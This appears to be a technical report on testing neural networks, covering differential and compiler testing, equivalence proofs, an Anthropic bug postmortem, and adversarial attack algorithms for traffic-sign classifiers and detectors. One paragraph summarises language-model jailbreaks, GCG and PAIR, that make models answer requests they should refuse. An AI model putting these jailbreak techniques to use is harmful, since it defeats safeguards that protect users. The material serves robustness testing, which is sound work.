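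Li and colleagues also tried five existing testing tools on known silent bugs, and together the tools found 33.8% of them. The tools found none of the bugs that arise when the compiler works out which calculations a program contains. The comparison would have caught these bugs, but the tools' test models lacked the kinds of code that trigger them. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite existing tests to resemble the known bugs, and found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

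Testing the right model on the right input may still miss a fault, because compilers keep compiled code and reuse it. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch program that first adds 6 and 3 and correctly returns 9. When it should next multiply the same numbers, it reuses the code for addition and returns 9 instead of 18. A test that ran only the multiplication would pass, because there would be no addition code to reuse.

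Their tool, Rondo, tests sequences of calls and compares three results for the same call: without the compiler, with freshly compiled code, and with whatever the compiler has kept from earlier calls. If the second result is right and the third is wrong, the leftover code or data caused the error. Rondo found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. Developers have confirmed 35 of the team's 39 reports. Running one program with and without the compiler gives the tester a much better reference than comparing rival libraries. More than 99% of Rondo's alarms were justified, whereas Herbold and Tunkel could not tell which of the differences between libraries were bugs.

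### A mismatch in production

A failure of this kind affected Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that made some answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another came from a faulty server configuration, and the third was a mismatch between the model and the code that ran it.

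Claude writes text in small units called tokens. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, including Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, the model calculated these probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits because that was faster. As a result, different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. This resembles the earlier example of 2.31 and 2.28, except that the best answer was lost rather than replaced by the second best.

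Anthropic had noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. The program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. When compiled for TPUs, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, although the same code gave correct results on a CPU.

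A comparison between CPU and TPU could have exposed this bug, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together). The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A tester who fed the model one input at a time and recorded every layer's output might have missed it. The comparison therefore has to include the deployed version as it will actually run.

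Anthropic's usual benchmarks missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact method, accepted a small loss of speed, and developed tests that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. A traffic-sign classifier has less chance to recover if the car acts on a single label.

### Finding inputs on which a compressed model differs

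A compressed model may label few pictures in an ordinary test set differently from the original model, so testers search for more such pictures. DiffChaser, a tool from 2019, altered existing pictures step by step until the two models gave them different labels.

Standard adversarial attacks are a poor way to find inputs on which a model and its compressed copy disagree. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial pictures of handwritten digits made the two models disagree. This is probably because an attack pushes a picture across the original model's decision boundary, and the compressed copy has almost the same boundary, so both versions misclassify the picture. A search for disagreements has to find pictures in the narrow strip between the two boundaries.

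A tester can find images near the decision boundary without any special tool by running the original model on unlabelled camera footage and sorting the images by the gap between the two highest scores, smallest first. The two versions are most likely to disagree on the images at the top of the list. This works well for differences caused by rounding and mild quantisation. However, a conversion bug can affect any image, so the tester should also compare the versions on images with large gaps.

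### Proving that two networks agree

A search that finds no disagreement does not prove that none exists. Equivalence verification tries to supply the proof for every input in a chosen region *X*, such as all versions of one picture in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The usual property is called ε-equivalence. For an original network f and its compressed version f′, it requires:

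|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

Calculating each network's range of possible outputs and subtracting one range from the other gives limits that are too wide to be useful, because it ignores the fact that both networks always get the same input. Suppose quantisation changes a single weight from 1.00 to 0.99, and the input is between 0 and 10. The original's output lies between 0 and 10 and the copy's between 0 and 9.9, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference anywhere from −9.9 to 10. The actual difference is 0.01 times the shared input, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

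ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two tools from 2020, exploit this by following the difference itself through the networks. At layer *k*, before the neuron's non-linear step, the difference is:

δₖ = (Wₖ − W′ₖ)xₖ₋₁ + W′ₖδₖ₋₁ + (bₖ − b′ₖ)

Here W and b are the original's weights and constant terms, W′ and b′ are the copy's, and x is the original's output from the previous layer. The first and last parts are the difference this layer adds, and the middle part is the difference passed on from the previous layer. The tool then has to estimate how the non-linear step changes δ, using bounds that may be too wide but never too narrow. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates that for two identical networks, every part is zero and the tool proves a difference of exactly zero.

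Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, improved the estimates in the tool VeryDiff. On pruned networks for reading handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, while the best general-purpose verifier proved it in 175. The general-purpose verifier found inputs that violate ε-equivalence in 110 cases, compared with 62 for VeryDiff. The researchers suspect that its built-in adversarial attacks explain this advantage.

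A proof of ε-equivalence does not guarantee equal labels, as the scores 2.31 and 2.28 show. Requiring equal labels everywhere in a large region usually fails, because any such region contains pictures for which the original's top scores are nearly tied, and pruning will change the label of some of them. Teuber and colleagues therefore require equal labels only where the original's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from its scores, is at least a fixed threshold δ. A confidence of δ means that the highest score leads every other by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). For 90% confidence the lead is at least about 2.2, so the label stays the same as long as no score moves by as much as 1.09. The guarantee does not cover pictures that the original labels with lower confidence, so its usefulness depends on how trustworthy that confidence is.

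The networks in these proofs are still small. VeryDiff's largest had three layers of 1,024 neurons, and its tests of the confidence-based property used networks with at most 80 neurons per layer. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reached five layers of 2,048 neurons on colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as those for the smaller German sign classifier. Its guarantee is weaker, because the difference has to stay within ε only for at least a set share of the inputs in the region, such as 99.99%. With 5% of the network pruned, this guarantee covered a 20% wider range of changes than a guarantee for every input. Only 30 randomly chosen pixels of each picture could change, and the 99.99% is a share of these random changes, not of the pictures a car will meet on the road.

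*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a tool that proved two implementations of a language model with 12 billion weights equivalent in under six minutes. The tool checks whether two programs for the same model carry out equivalent calculations, so it is suited to checking a conversion between frameworks. It doesn't measure how much a pruned copy differs from the original.

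Most proofs also don't account for the rounding errors that make deployed models differ from trained ones. Teuber and colleagues left quantised networks out of their evaluation because, they note, the available equivalence tools offer no sound argument that their results hold under computer rounding. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) likewise calls the assumption of exact arithmetic unrealistic for real computers. A developer who has such a proof still needs to run both versions on the actual chips.

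### Testing a new version after retraining

Developers retrain a sign classifier to add new signs or correct known errors, so they want some of its labels to change. The old version is therefore a weaker reference for the retrained one than an original model is for its quantised copy. Retraining can alter every weight, so differences between the two versions' layers mean little, and it is more useful to compare their labels.

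On labelled pictures, the tester counts the answers that became wrong and those that became right, as in the table above. An update that corrects 200 errors and introduces 80 raises accuracy, but a car that used to recognise a certain stop sign may now miss it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe this risk and mention DRFuzz, a tool that alters existing pictures to find such new errors.

Some of these changes are unrelated to the new training data. Training involves random choices, so even retraining on the old data would change some labels. A developer who is able to do that retraining can see how many changes to expect from chance alone. If retraining on the old data changes 150 labels and the real update changes 160, the new data have probably had little effect, and repeating the update may produce different errors from the 80 new ones. The developer still has to judge those 80 errors,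 because they are in the version that will be on the road.

Testers should also be suspicious when an update changes too few of a model's answers. Ge and colleagues cite a report of a compiled PyTorch model that kept using its old weights after a user loaded new ones. A tester who looked only for new errors would have passed that update, because every answer was the same as before. The test set for a new version should therefore include pictures that the old version got wrong and the update is meant to correct.

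## How adversarial inputs are computed

An adversarial attack needs only one model and a picture whose correct label is known, whereas comparing two models requires inputs on which they differ. In a white-box attack, which ETSI calls full knowledge, the tester can read the model's weights and calculate how each pixel affects the scores. In a black-box attack, or zero knowledge, the tester can only submit pictures and look at the outputs.

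### The search as an optimisation problem

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on one picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a classifier gives "stop" a probability of 99% on a picture of a stop sign, the loss is 0.01. At 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as this problem:

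maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change to it, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. The bars stand for some measure of size.

A tester can also look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as:

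minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel value between 0 and 1

C(x + δ) is the label that the model assigns to the perturbed input, and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack is targeted because the attacker chooses t. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the condition becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label.

A stop sign has 42 possible wrong labels in the German collection, and some are much more dangerous than others. Carlini and Wagner ran their targeted attacks with a random wrong label, the easiest one to produce and the hardest. For a safety test, choosing target labels by how dangerously the car would respond makes more sense, such as "priority road" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack might produce "no entry", which would probably make the car brake anyway.

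Searching for the smallest change takes more computation but gives the tester more information. Suppose four pictures need changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 before the label flips. At a budget of 0.03 the model withstands the attack on two of the four, and at 0.06 on one. A search with a fixed budget gives only one of these results per run. For large networks, neither search is certain to find the best answer, so there may be a smaller harmful change than the one the attack found.

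### Measuring the size of a change

Three norms are in common use. L0 counts the values that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value:

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

An L0 budget lets a few pixels change completely, while an L∞ budget lets every pixel change a little.

A budget can be interpreted only with its norm and scale. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for colour photographs, on pixel values from 0 to 255, so the second budget is only about a tenth of the first. L0 budgets also depend on how changes are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, but in the earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), such a pixel counts three times.

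A budget can also be too large to make sense. On the scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label them all correctly. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that shows only that the attack was weak.

None of these norms matches how people perceive differences between pictures. If a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, nearly every pixel value may change, but the sign looks the same. ETSI therefore also lists an attack that rotates and shifts the picture and uses no norm. It has only three settings, an angle and two distances, so a tester can try a grid of combinations.

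### An example with three inputs

Suppose a model calculates a score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ and answers "stop" if the score is positive. The input is (0.5, 0.4, −0.1), with one negative value because developers often rescale pixel values to centre on zero. The score is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, so an attacker has to lower it by 0.3 to reach the decision boundary.

If the attacker may change all three values by the same amount ε, the best choice is to lower the first and third and raise the second. The score then falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 3), so an ε of 0.05 is enough. To minimize the L2 distance, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its weight, which takes a distance of 0.3 / √(2² + 1² + 3²), or about 0.080. If the attacker may change only one value, the third is the best choice because it has the largest weight, and it has to fall by 0.1. The first would have to fall by 0.15, and the second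 would have to rise by 0.3.

| Change to the three values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05) | 3 | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| (−0.043, +0.021, −0.064) | 3 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| (0, 0, −0.1) | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

All three changes bring the score to zero, and any further step in the same direction changes the label. The norm determines which change is smallest.

### Why small changes add up

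A change of 0.05 to each of three inputs is easy to notice, but a picture has thousands of inputs, so much smaller changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if a linear model has n weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε × m × n. As n grows, the effect on the score grows too, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

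The smaller German-sign model takes 3,072 values. Suppose a linear model of that size has weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 1.2, although nobody could see the difference.

Random noise of the same size typically moves this model's score by only about 0.02, about 55 times less than the adversarial change does, because about half of the random changes push the score up and half push it down. The traffic-sign models of Berghoff and colleagues showed the same contrast.

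Training on random noise does little to protect a model from adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a handwritten-digit network mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial images. Training such a network with random noise left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial images cut it to 17.9%.

### The fast gradient sign method

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues reported that invisible changes to a photograph could alter the label a network gave it. Other networks often mislabelled the same altered photograph. The team found each change, δ, with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. They minimised c‖δ‖² plus the loss for the wrong label they wanted, and adjusted the constant c until the change was as small as possible. This method was too slow to repeat throughout training.

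Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with a small change in each pixel value. Training software already computes such gradients for the weights and can do the same for the input. The tester runs the image through the model, computes the gradient by backpropagation, and moves each pixel value up or down by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry. For a targeted attack, the tester uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

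The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient per picture. It gives the best L∞ change in the three-input example, as it does for any linear model with two classes. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25.

The fast gradient sign method is limited because it assumes that the loss rises linearly across the whole perturbation budget. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so the single step can end at an input that doesn't fool the network. When Carlini and Wagner tried to make a network assign randomly chosen wrong labels to photographs, the method succeeded for 2% of them, while taking many small steps succeeded for 99%.

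Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images altered with the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single step. The network then labelled 95.1% of such images correctly, compared with 90.3% of unaltered ones, but its accuracy against a multi-step attack was 0.0%. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that the single-step method makes, so a tester who used only that method would have approved it.

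### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π brings the result back inside the budget. If a pixel started at 120 and the budget is 8, its value must stay between 112 and 128, so if a step takes it to 130, Π reduces it to 128. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a tester can repeat it from several such points. ETSI calls the version that starts from the original picture the basic iterative method.

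Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train models as well as to attack them. At each training step they altered the pictures to raise the loss, then adjusted the weights to lower it again. These were their results in 2017 for a network trained this way on small colour photographs, with a budget of 8:

| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
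| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

PGD with 40 steps and one start reduced the accuracy of a similarly trained network for handwritten digits to 93.2%. With 100 steps and 20 starts, it reduced accuracy to 89.3%. The stronger version requires 2,000 gradients per picture, which would be about 25 million for the 12,630 German test pictures.

For several pictures, the researchers also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended in many different places but with similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has not held up well, because PGD depends on the step size and the loss, and its user can choose either one badly.

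### An automatic step size and a better loss

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets the step size automatically. The user chooses only the number of steps. The algorithm starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, so it can cross the whole permitted region, and reduces the step size when progress slows.

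With 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best picture so far. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

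The choice of loss turned out to matter more than the step size. Cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident. Suppose the scores for three signs are 5, 3 and 1, which gives the first a probability of 87%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, but the probability of the second sign becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, so PGD cannot change the input.

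Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5, and scores of 500, 300 and 100 give the same value. The value is positive only when the model gives a wrong label.

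They compared the versions on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ attacks. They measured robust accuracy, here the share of pictures for which the attack found no adversarial example. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD setting and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

Even with this loss, an attack can search in a poor direction if one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes this problem, called imbalanced gradients. On 16 of 20 defended models, an attack that treats the parts separately did better than AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD.

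### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change instead of fixing a budget. For the L2 norm, they minimise a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest score apart from t − score of t, −κ)

The first term keeps the change small, and f pushes the model towards the target label t. If "speed limit 50" has a score of 2.31 and the target "speed limit 60" has 2.28, f is 0.03. With κ set to 0, f reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and after that only the size of the change matters. A higher κ makes the attack continue until the target's score leads by κ.

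The pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which makes it harder to use the more efficient optimisation algorithms. The attack avoids this problem by writing each value as (tanh(w) + 1) / 2, which always lies in that range, and searching over w. It repeats the search for different values of c. The label never changes if c is too small, but if c is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target label and ends with a bigger change than necessary.

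In the tests that compared different choices of f, the attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one picture and one target. Trying all 42 wrong labels for a single stop sign would take 8.4 million gradients. The number of steps was generous, since 1,000 usually came within 5% of the best result. Even so, the attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

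Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every picture. Distillation had made the scores so large that the gradient of cross-entropy was nearly always zero, as in the example with 500, 300 and 100. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoided this problem by working on the scores directly.

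The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributes least each time, until the attack fails. On colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, it had to change 13 of the 1,024 pixels on average to reach a random wrong label. JSMA, which adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them, needed 58. The L∞ version penalises every change above a limit and lowers the limit by a tenth after each success.

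ETSI notes that the attack always succeeds because it doesn't limit the size of the change. A 100% success rate is therefore uninformative about a model unless the tester also reports how large the changes were. The changes can also be so small that saving the image erases them, because image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A tester should round the values and run the model again before recording a failure.

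### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted an efficient way to measure how far a picture is from the decision boundary. Their method treats the network as if it were linear around the current picture, calculates the shortest way to the boundary, moves there and repeats the calculation until the label changes. With two classes, the step is:

δ = −s(x) · ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖²

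In the three-input example, this gives −0.3 × (2, −1, 3) / 14, the change in the middle row of the table. One step is enough because that model is exactly linear.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other label's boundary. It divides the gap between that label's score and the current label's score by the size of the difference between the two scores' gradients, then moves the input toward the label with the smallest result. This is not always the label with the second-highest score. For example, if "speed limit 60" is 0.5 behind and the gradient difference has size 5, its boundary is about 0.10 away. If "speed limit 80" is 1.0 behind but the gradient difference has size 20, its boundary is closer, at about 0.05.

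Each DeepFool step can need a gradient for every label, up to 43 for the sign classifier. The method is untargeted and is not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack on networks from 2016. DeepFool's average L2 change was 0.85 on small colour photographs and 0.91 on larger ones, while theirs was 0.17 and 0.32. A developer who used DeepFool's distance as a safety margin would have overstated the margin by up to a factor of five.

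The fast adaptive boundary attack, from 2020, uses the same idea but keeps moving the picture back towards the original. After it finds a picture that the model labels wrongly, it continues to search for one closer to the original.

### Attacks that see only outputs

An outside laboratory may have to test a classifier without access to its weights. If the model returns its scores, the laboratory can estimate the gradient. The ZOO attack (zeroth-order optimisation) raises one value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two outputs:

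gradient for value i ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ means that only value i changes. In the three-input example, raising the third value by 0.01 gives a score of 0.33, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.27. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in inputs gives 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, the correct weight.

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value, which comes to 6,144 queries for a 32-by-32 colour image and 536,406 for a 299-by-299 one. ZOO reduces the number of queries by working on a few randomly chosen values at a time, starting with coarse changes and favouring the pixels that matter most. A related method, SPSA, changes all values at once in a random direction. It needs fewer queries per estimate, but the estimates are rougher and it has many settings to tune.

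Square, an attack from 2020, does not use gradients. It repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeping each change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake, and stops at the first wrong label. Croce and Hein allow it up to 5,000 queries per picture. For the 12,630 German test pictures, that is at most about 63 million queries, which would take about 17.5 hours with a classifier that handles 1,000 pictures a second.

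The boundary attack needs only the model's final label. It starts with a change so large that the model gets the picture wrong, then moves back towards the original until it is close to the decision boundary. It then takes small random steps along the boundary, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong and the picture moves closer to the original.

The boundary attack can succeed where PGD fails. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD could not fool their digit-recognition network even with an L2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change what a person would read. The boundary attack, run for 2,000 steps, fooled the network with much smaller changes. The network had probably learned to turn each pixel black or white at an early stage of processing, which hid the gradient that PGD needs.

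The remaining option is to attack a surrogate, a different model that the tester trains for the same task, for example on pictures labelled by the target. The tester runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and tries the resulting inputs on the target. This relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples to fool more than one model. Mądry and colleagues reduced the photograph network's accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% with a direct seven-step PGD attack. Adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed on a copy trained only on unaltered pictures reduced it just to 86.0%.

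### How ETSI rates the methods

ETSI TR 104 066 rates more than a dozen such techniques. The table shows its ratings for the methods above and settings taken from the original tests or from simple counting. ETSI's quality rating measures how close the altered input stays to the original.

| Method | Access | Work per picture | Computational efficiency (ETSI) | Query efficiency (ETSI) | Quality (ETSI) |
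|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Full | 1 gradient | High | High | Low |
| PGD | Full | 7 to 2,000 gradients | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini-Wagner | Full | Up to 200,000 gradients per target | Low | Low | Very high |
| DeepFool | Full | Up to 1 gradient per label and step | High | Low | High |
| ZOO | Scores | 2 queries per value and step | Low | Medium | High |
| Square | Scores | Up to 5,000 queries | Medium | Low | Medium |
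| Boundary attack | Labels | Thousands of queries | Low | Low | Medium |
| Surrogate model | Outputs | Training, then a white-box attack | Low | Low | As for the attack used |

Some of these ratings are doubtful. ETSI's table lists Square's query efficiency as low, but the text of the same report describes it as high. The table also rates GenAttack, which generates adversarial images with a genetic algorithm, below ZOO, although according to the text GenAttack can work with fewer queries. The text is more plausible in both cases, since ZOO can use thousands of queries for a single gradient estimate.

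ETSI gives both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack its lowest rating for computational efficiency, although Carlini-Wagner can need a hundred times as many gradients as PGD. Croce and Hein say PGD takes little computation, and Auto-PGD is the fastest of the four attacks in their set. ETSI may have rated PGD so low because it was comparing PGD with the single-step method.

The quality ratings depend on the norm. For L2, Carlini and Wagner's attack finds clearly smaller changes than the earlier attacks. For L∞, its average change on small photographs was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the basic iterative method, which ETSI rates two grades lower. Quality doesn't matter when the test fixes a budget, because every change within the budget counts equally.

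The query rating for surrogate models assumes that the tester must query the target to train the surrogate. A tester who has the training data, as many manufacturers' own teams do, needs to query the target only for the final check.

More recent work also suggests that attacks with less access to the model are not necessarily weaker. *ColorFD* (2026) attacks detectors that look for aircraft in aerial pictures, estimating gradients from small differences in the output, as ZOO does. On three detectors, it matched or beat white-box attacks. Testers would therefore be safer treating ETSI's table as a list of candidates and measuring the effort and success of each on the actual model.

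### Attacks on detectors and other models

Because a detector has to find signs as well as name them, it can fail in more ways than a classifier. *LipSSD* (2026) lists four: an attack can remove correct boxes, create boxes where there is nothing, change the labels, or make the detector slower. The tester still searches for a change that stays within a budget and maximises an objective, but has to decide which failure the objective should reward. A missing box is probably the worst failure for a stop sign, but with emergency braking, detecting a pedestrian who isn't there could also cause a crash.

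Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes and then delete the duplicates. Daedalus, an attack from 2021, targets this deletion stage. AFOG, from 2025, learns which regions of a picture are most vulnerable and concentrates the change there. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) reports that AFOG works on both main network designs, convolutional networks and transformers. The paper examines whether testers can predict from the unaltered picture how hard it will be to make a person vanish from the detector's output. Testers normally learn this only by running the attack, so a reliable prediction would save a lot of computation.

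*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) optimises the outline of a shape instead of individual pixels. One target, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions and then examines them, so the attack has to suppress the output of both stages. With the most detailed shapes, the detector's confidence fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell by only 0.11.

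A likely reason is that average precision depends mainly on how the detector ranks its boxes. If the confidence of every correct box falls but most still rank above the false ones, the score hardly changes. But a car that ignores boxes below a fixed confidence would miss the objects whose boxes fall below it. The tester should therefore apply the same cut-off as the car.

Many attacks on detectors use printable patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trains a patch against the YOLOv10 detector, retrains the detector to resist it, computes a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeats the process. Patches from later rounds also worked better than earlier ones on detectors that were not used in the process. Training on adversarial patches was not enough to protect the detector.

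Attacks on language models need a different method because a word, unlike a number, cannot change by 0.01. Talluri describes GCG, which uses gradients to choose short pieces of text and appends them to a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. Another attack, PAIR, uses only the model's outputs. A second language model keeps rewriting the request, and succeeds in 60% to 80% of cases with about 20 queries. Changing the search objective raised the success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50%.

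### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. After the discovery in 2013, a common guess was that deep networks are so non-linear that they leave small pockets of wrong answers between the training pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too close to linear, so many tiny changes add up, as in the example with 3,072 values. Their best evidence is that linear classifiers are vulnerable too.

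Carlini and Wagner found some support for the linear account of adversarial examples. As they moved in a straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version, the target label's score changed almost linearly. But networks are not linear throughout the perturbation budget. If they were, the fast gradient sign method would work as well as PGD, and it clearly doesn't. Mądry and colleagues also found harmful changes that point partly against the gradient at the original picture. The linear account seems to explain why adversarial examples are so common, but it does not fully describe how networks behave within a larger budget.

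Mądry and colleagues emphasize network size more. A simple boundary may separate the training pictures but cut through the small regions of permitted changes around them. A boundary that avoids all these regions has to be more complicated, so it needs a larger network. In their tests, a network with layers ten times as wide kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.7% for the narrower one. This gain is small for so much extra capacity, so size can hardly be the only factor.

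Another explanation, from 2019, is that the vulnerability comes from the data. Pictures may contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, and a small change to the picture can disturb these patterns. ETSI cites these patterns, called non-robust features, as one reason an adversarial example often fools several models, since models trained on similar data would learn the same ones. If this is right, a network can be vulnerable because it has learned its training data well, and collecting more pictures of the same kind would not help.

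## Searching for inputs on which two models disagree

An adversarial attack uses one model's gradients to find a picture that the model gets wrong. A tester can use the gradients of two models to search for pictures on which they disagree. Differential testing needs such a search because two accurate models rarely disagree on ordinary pictures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared two networks that classify handwritten digits, with accuracies of 99.26% and 99.50%, and found that they gave different labels to only 82 of the 10,000 test pictures.

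As with compressed models, attacking only one of the two models is not enough to make them disagree. In the earlier example with three inputs, the model calculates s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ and outputs "stop" if s is positive. Suppose the reference applies the same rule to r = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃. On the input (0.5, 0.4, −0.1), s is 0.3 and r is 0.4, so both output "stop". An attack on the first model with an L∞ budget of 0.1 changes the input to (0.4, 0.5, −0.2). The scores fall to −0.3 and −0.1, so both models are now wrong, and comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

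If the tester tries to increase r − s instead, the first two values cancel and only the third matters. Lowering it by 0.15 gives s = −0.15 and r = 0.1, so the models disagree. Lowering it by more than 0.2 would make both scores negative again, so the search must stay below that limit.

### How DeepXplore searches

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built this kind of search into a tool that tests two or more models together. The tester supplies unlabelled pictures, called seeds, to which all the models give the same label c. For each seed, the tool picks one model j at random and changes the picture to increase this objective:

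Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k assigns to label c, and the sum covers every model except j. The first term keeps those models confident in the original label, while the second lowers model j's confidence in it. In the third term, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. This term raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated, which makes the search less likely to find the same fault repeatedly. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

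DeepXplore calculates the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the pixel values, adjusts it to fit the tester's constraints, and adds a multiple of it to the image. It repeats this until model j's label differs from the others'. The procedure resembles PGD but has no perturbation budget. DeepXplore compares model j's label with the other models' labels rather than with the original label, so it can make clearly visible changes.

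Constraints keep the pictures realistic. One allows only uniform changes in brightness. Another confines the changes to a single rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens, and a third allows only small dark patches, to imitate dirt. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but may not remove any, so the app keeps working.

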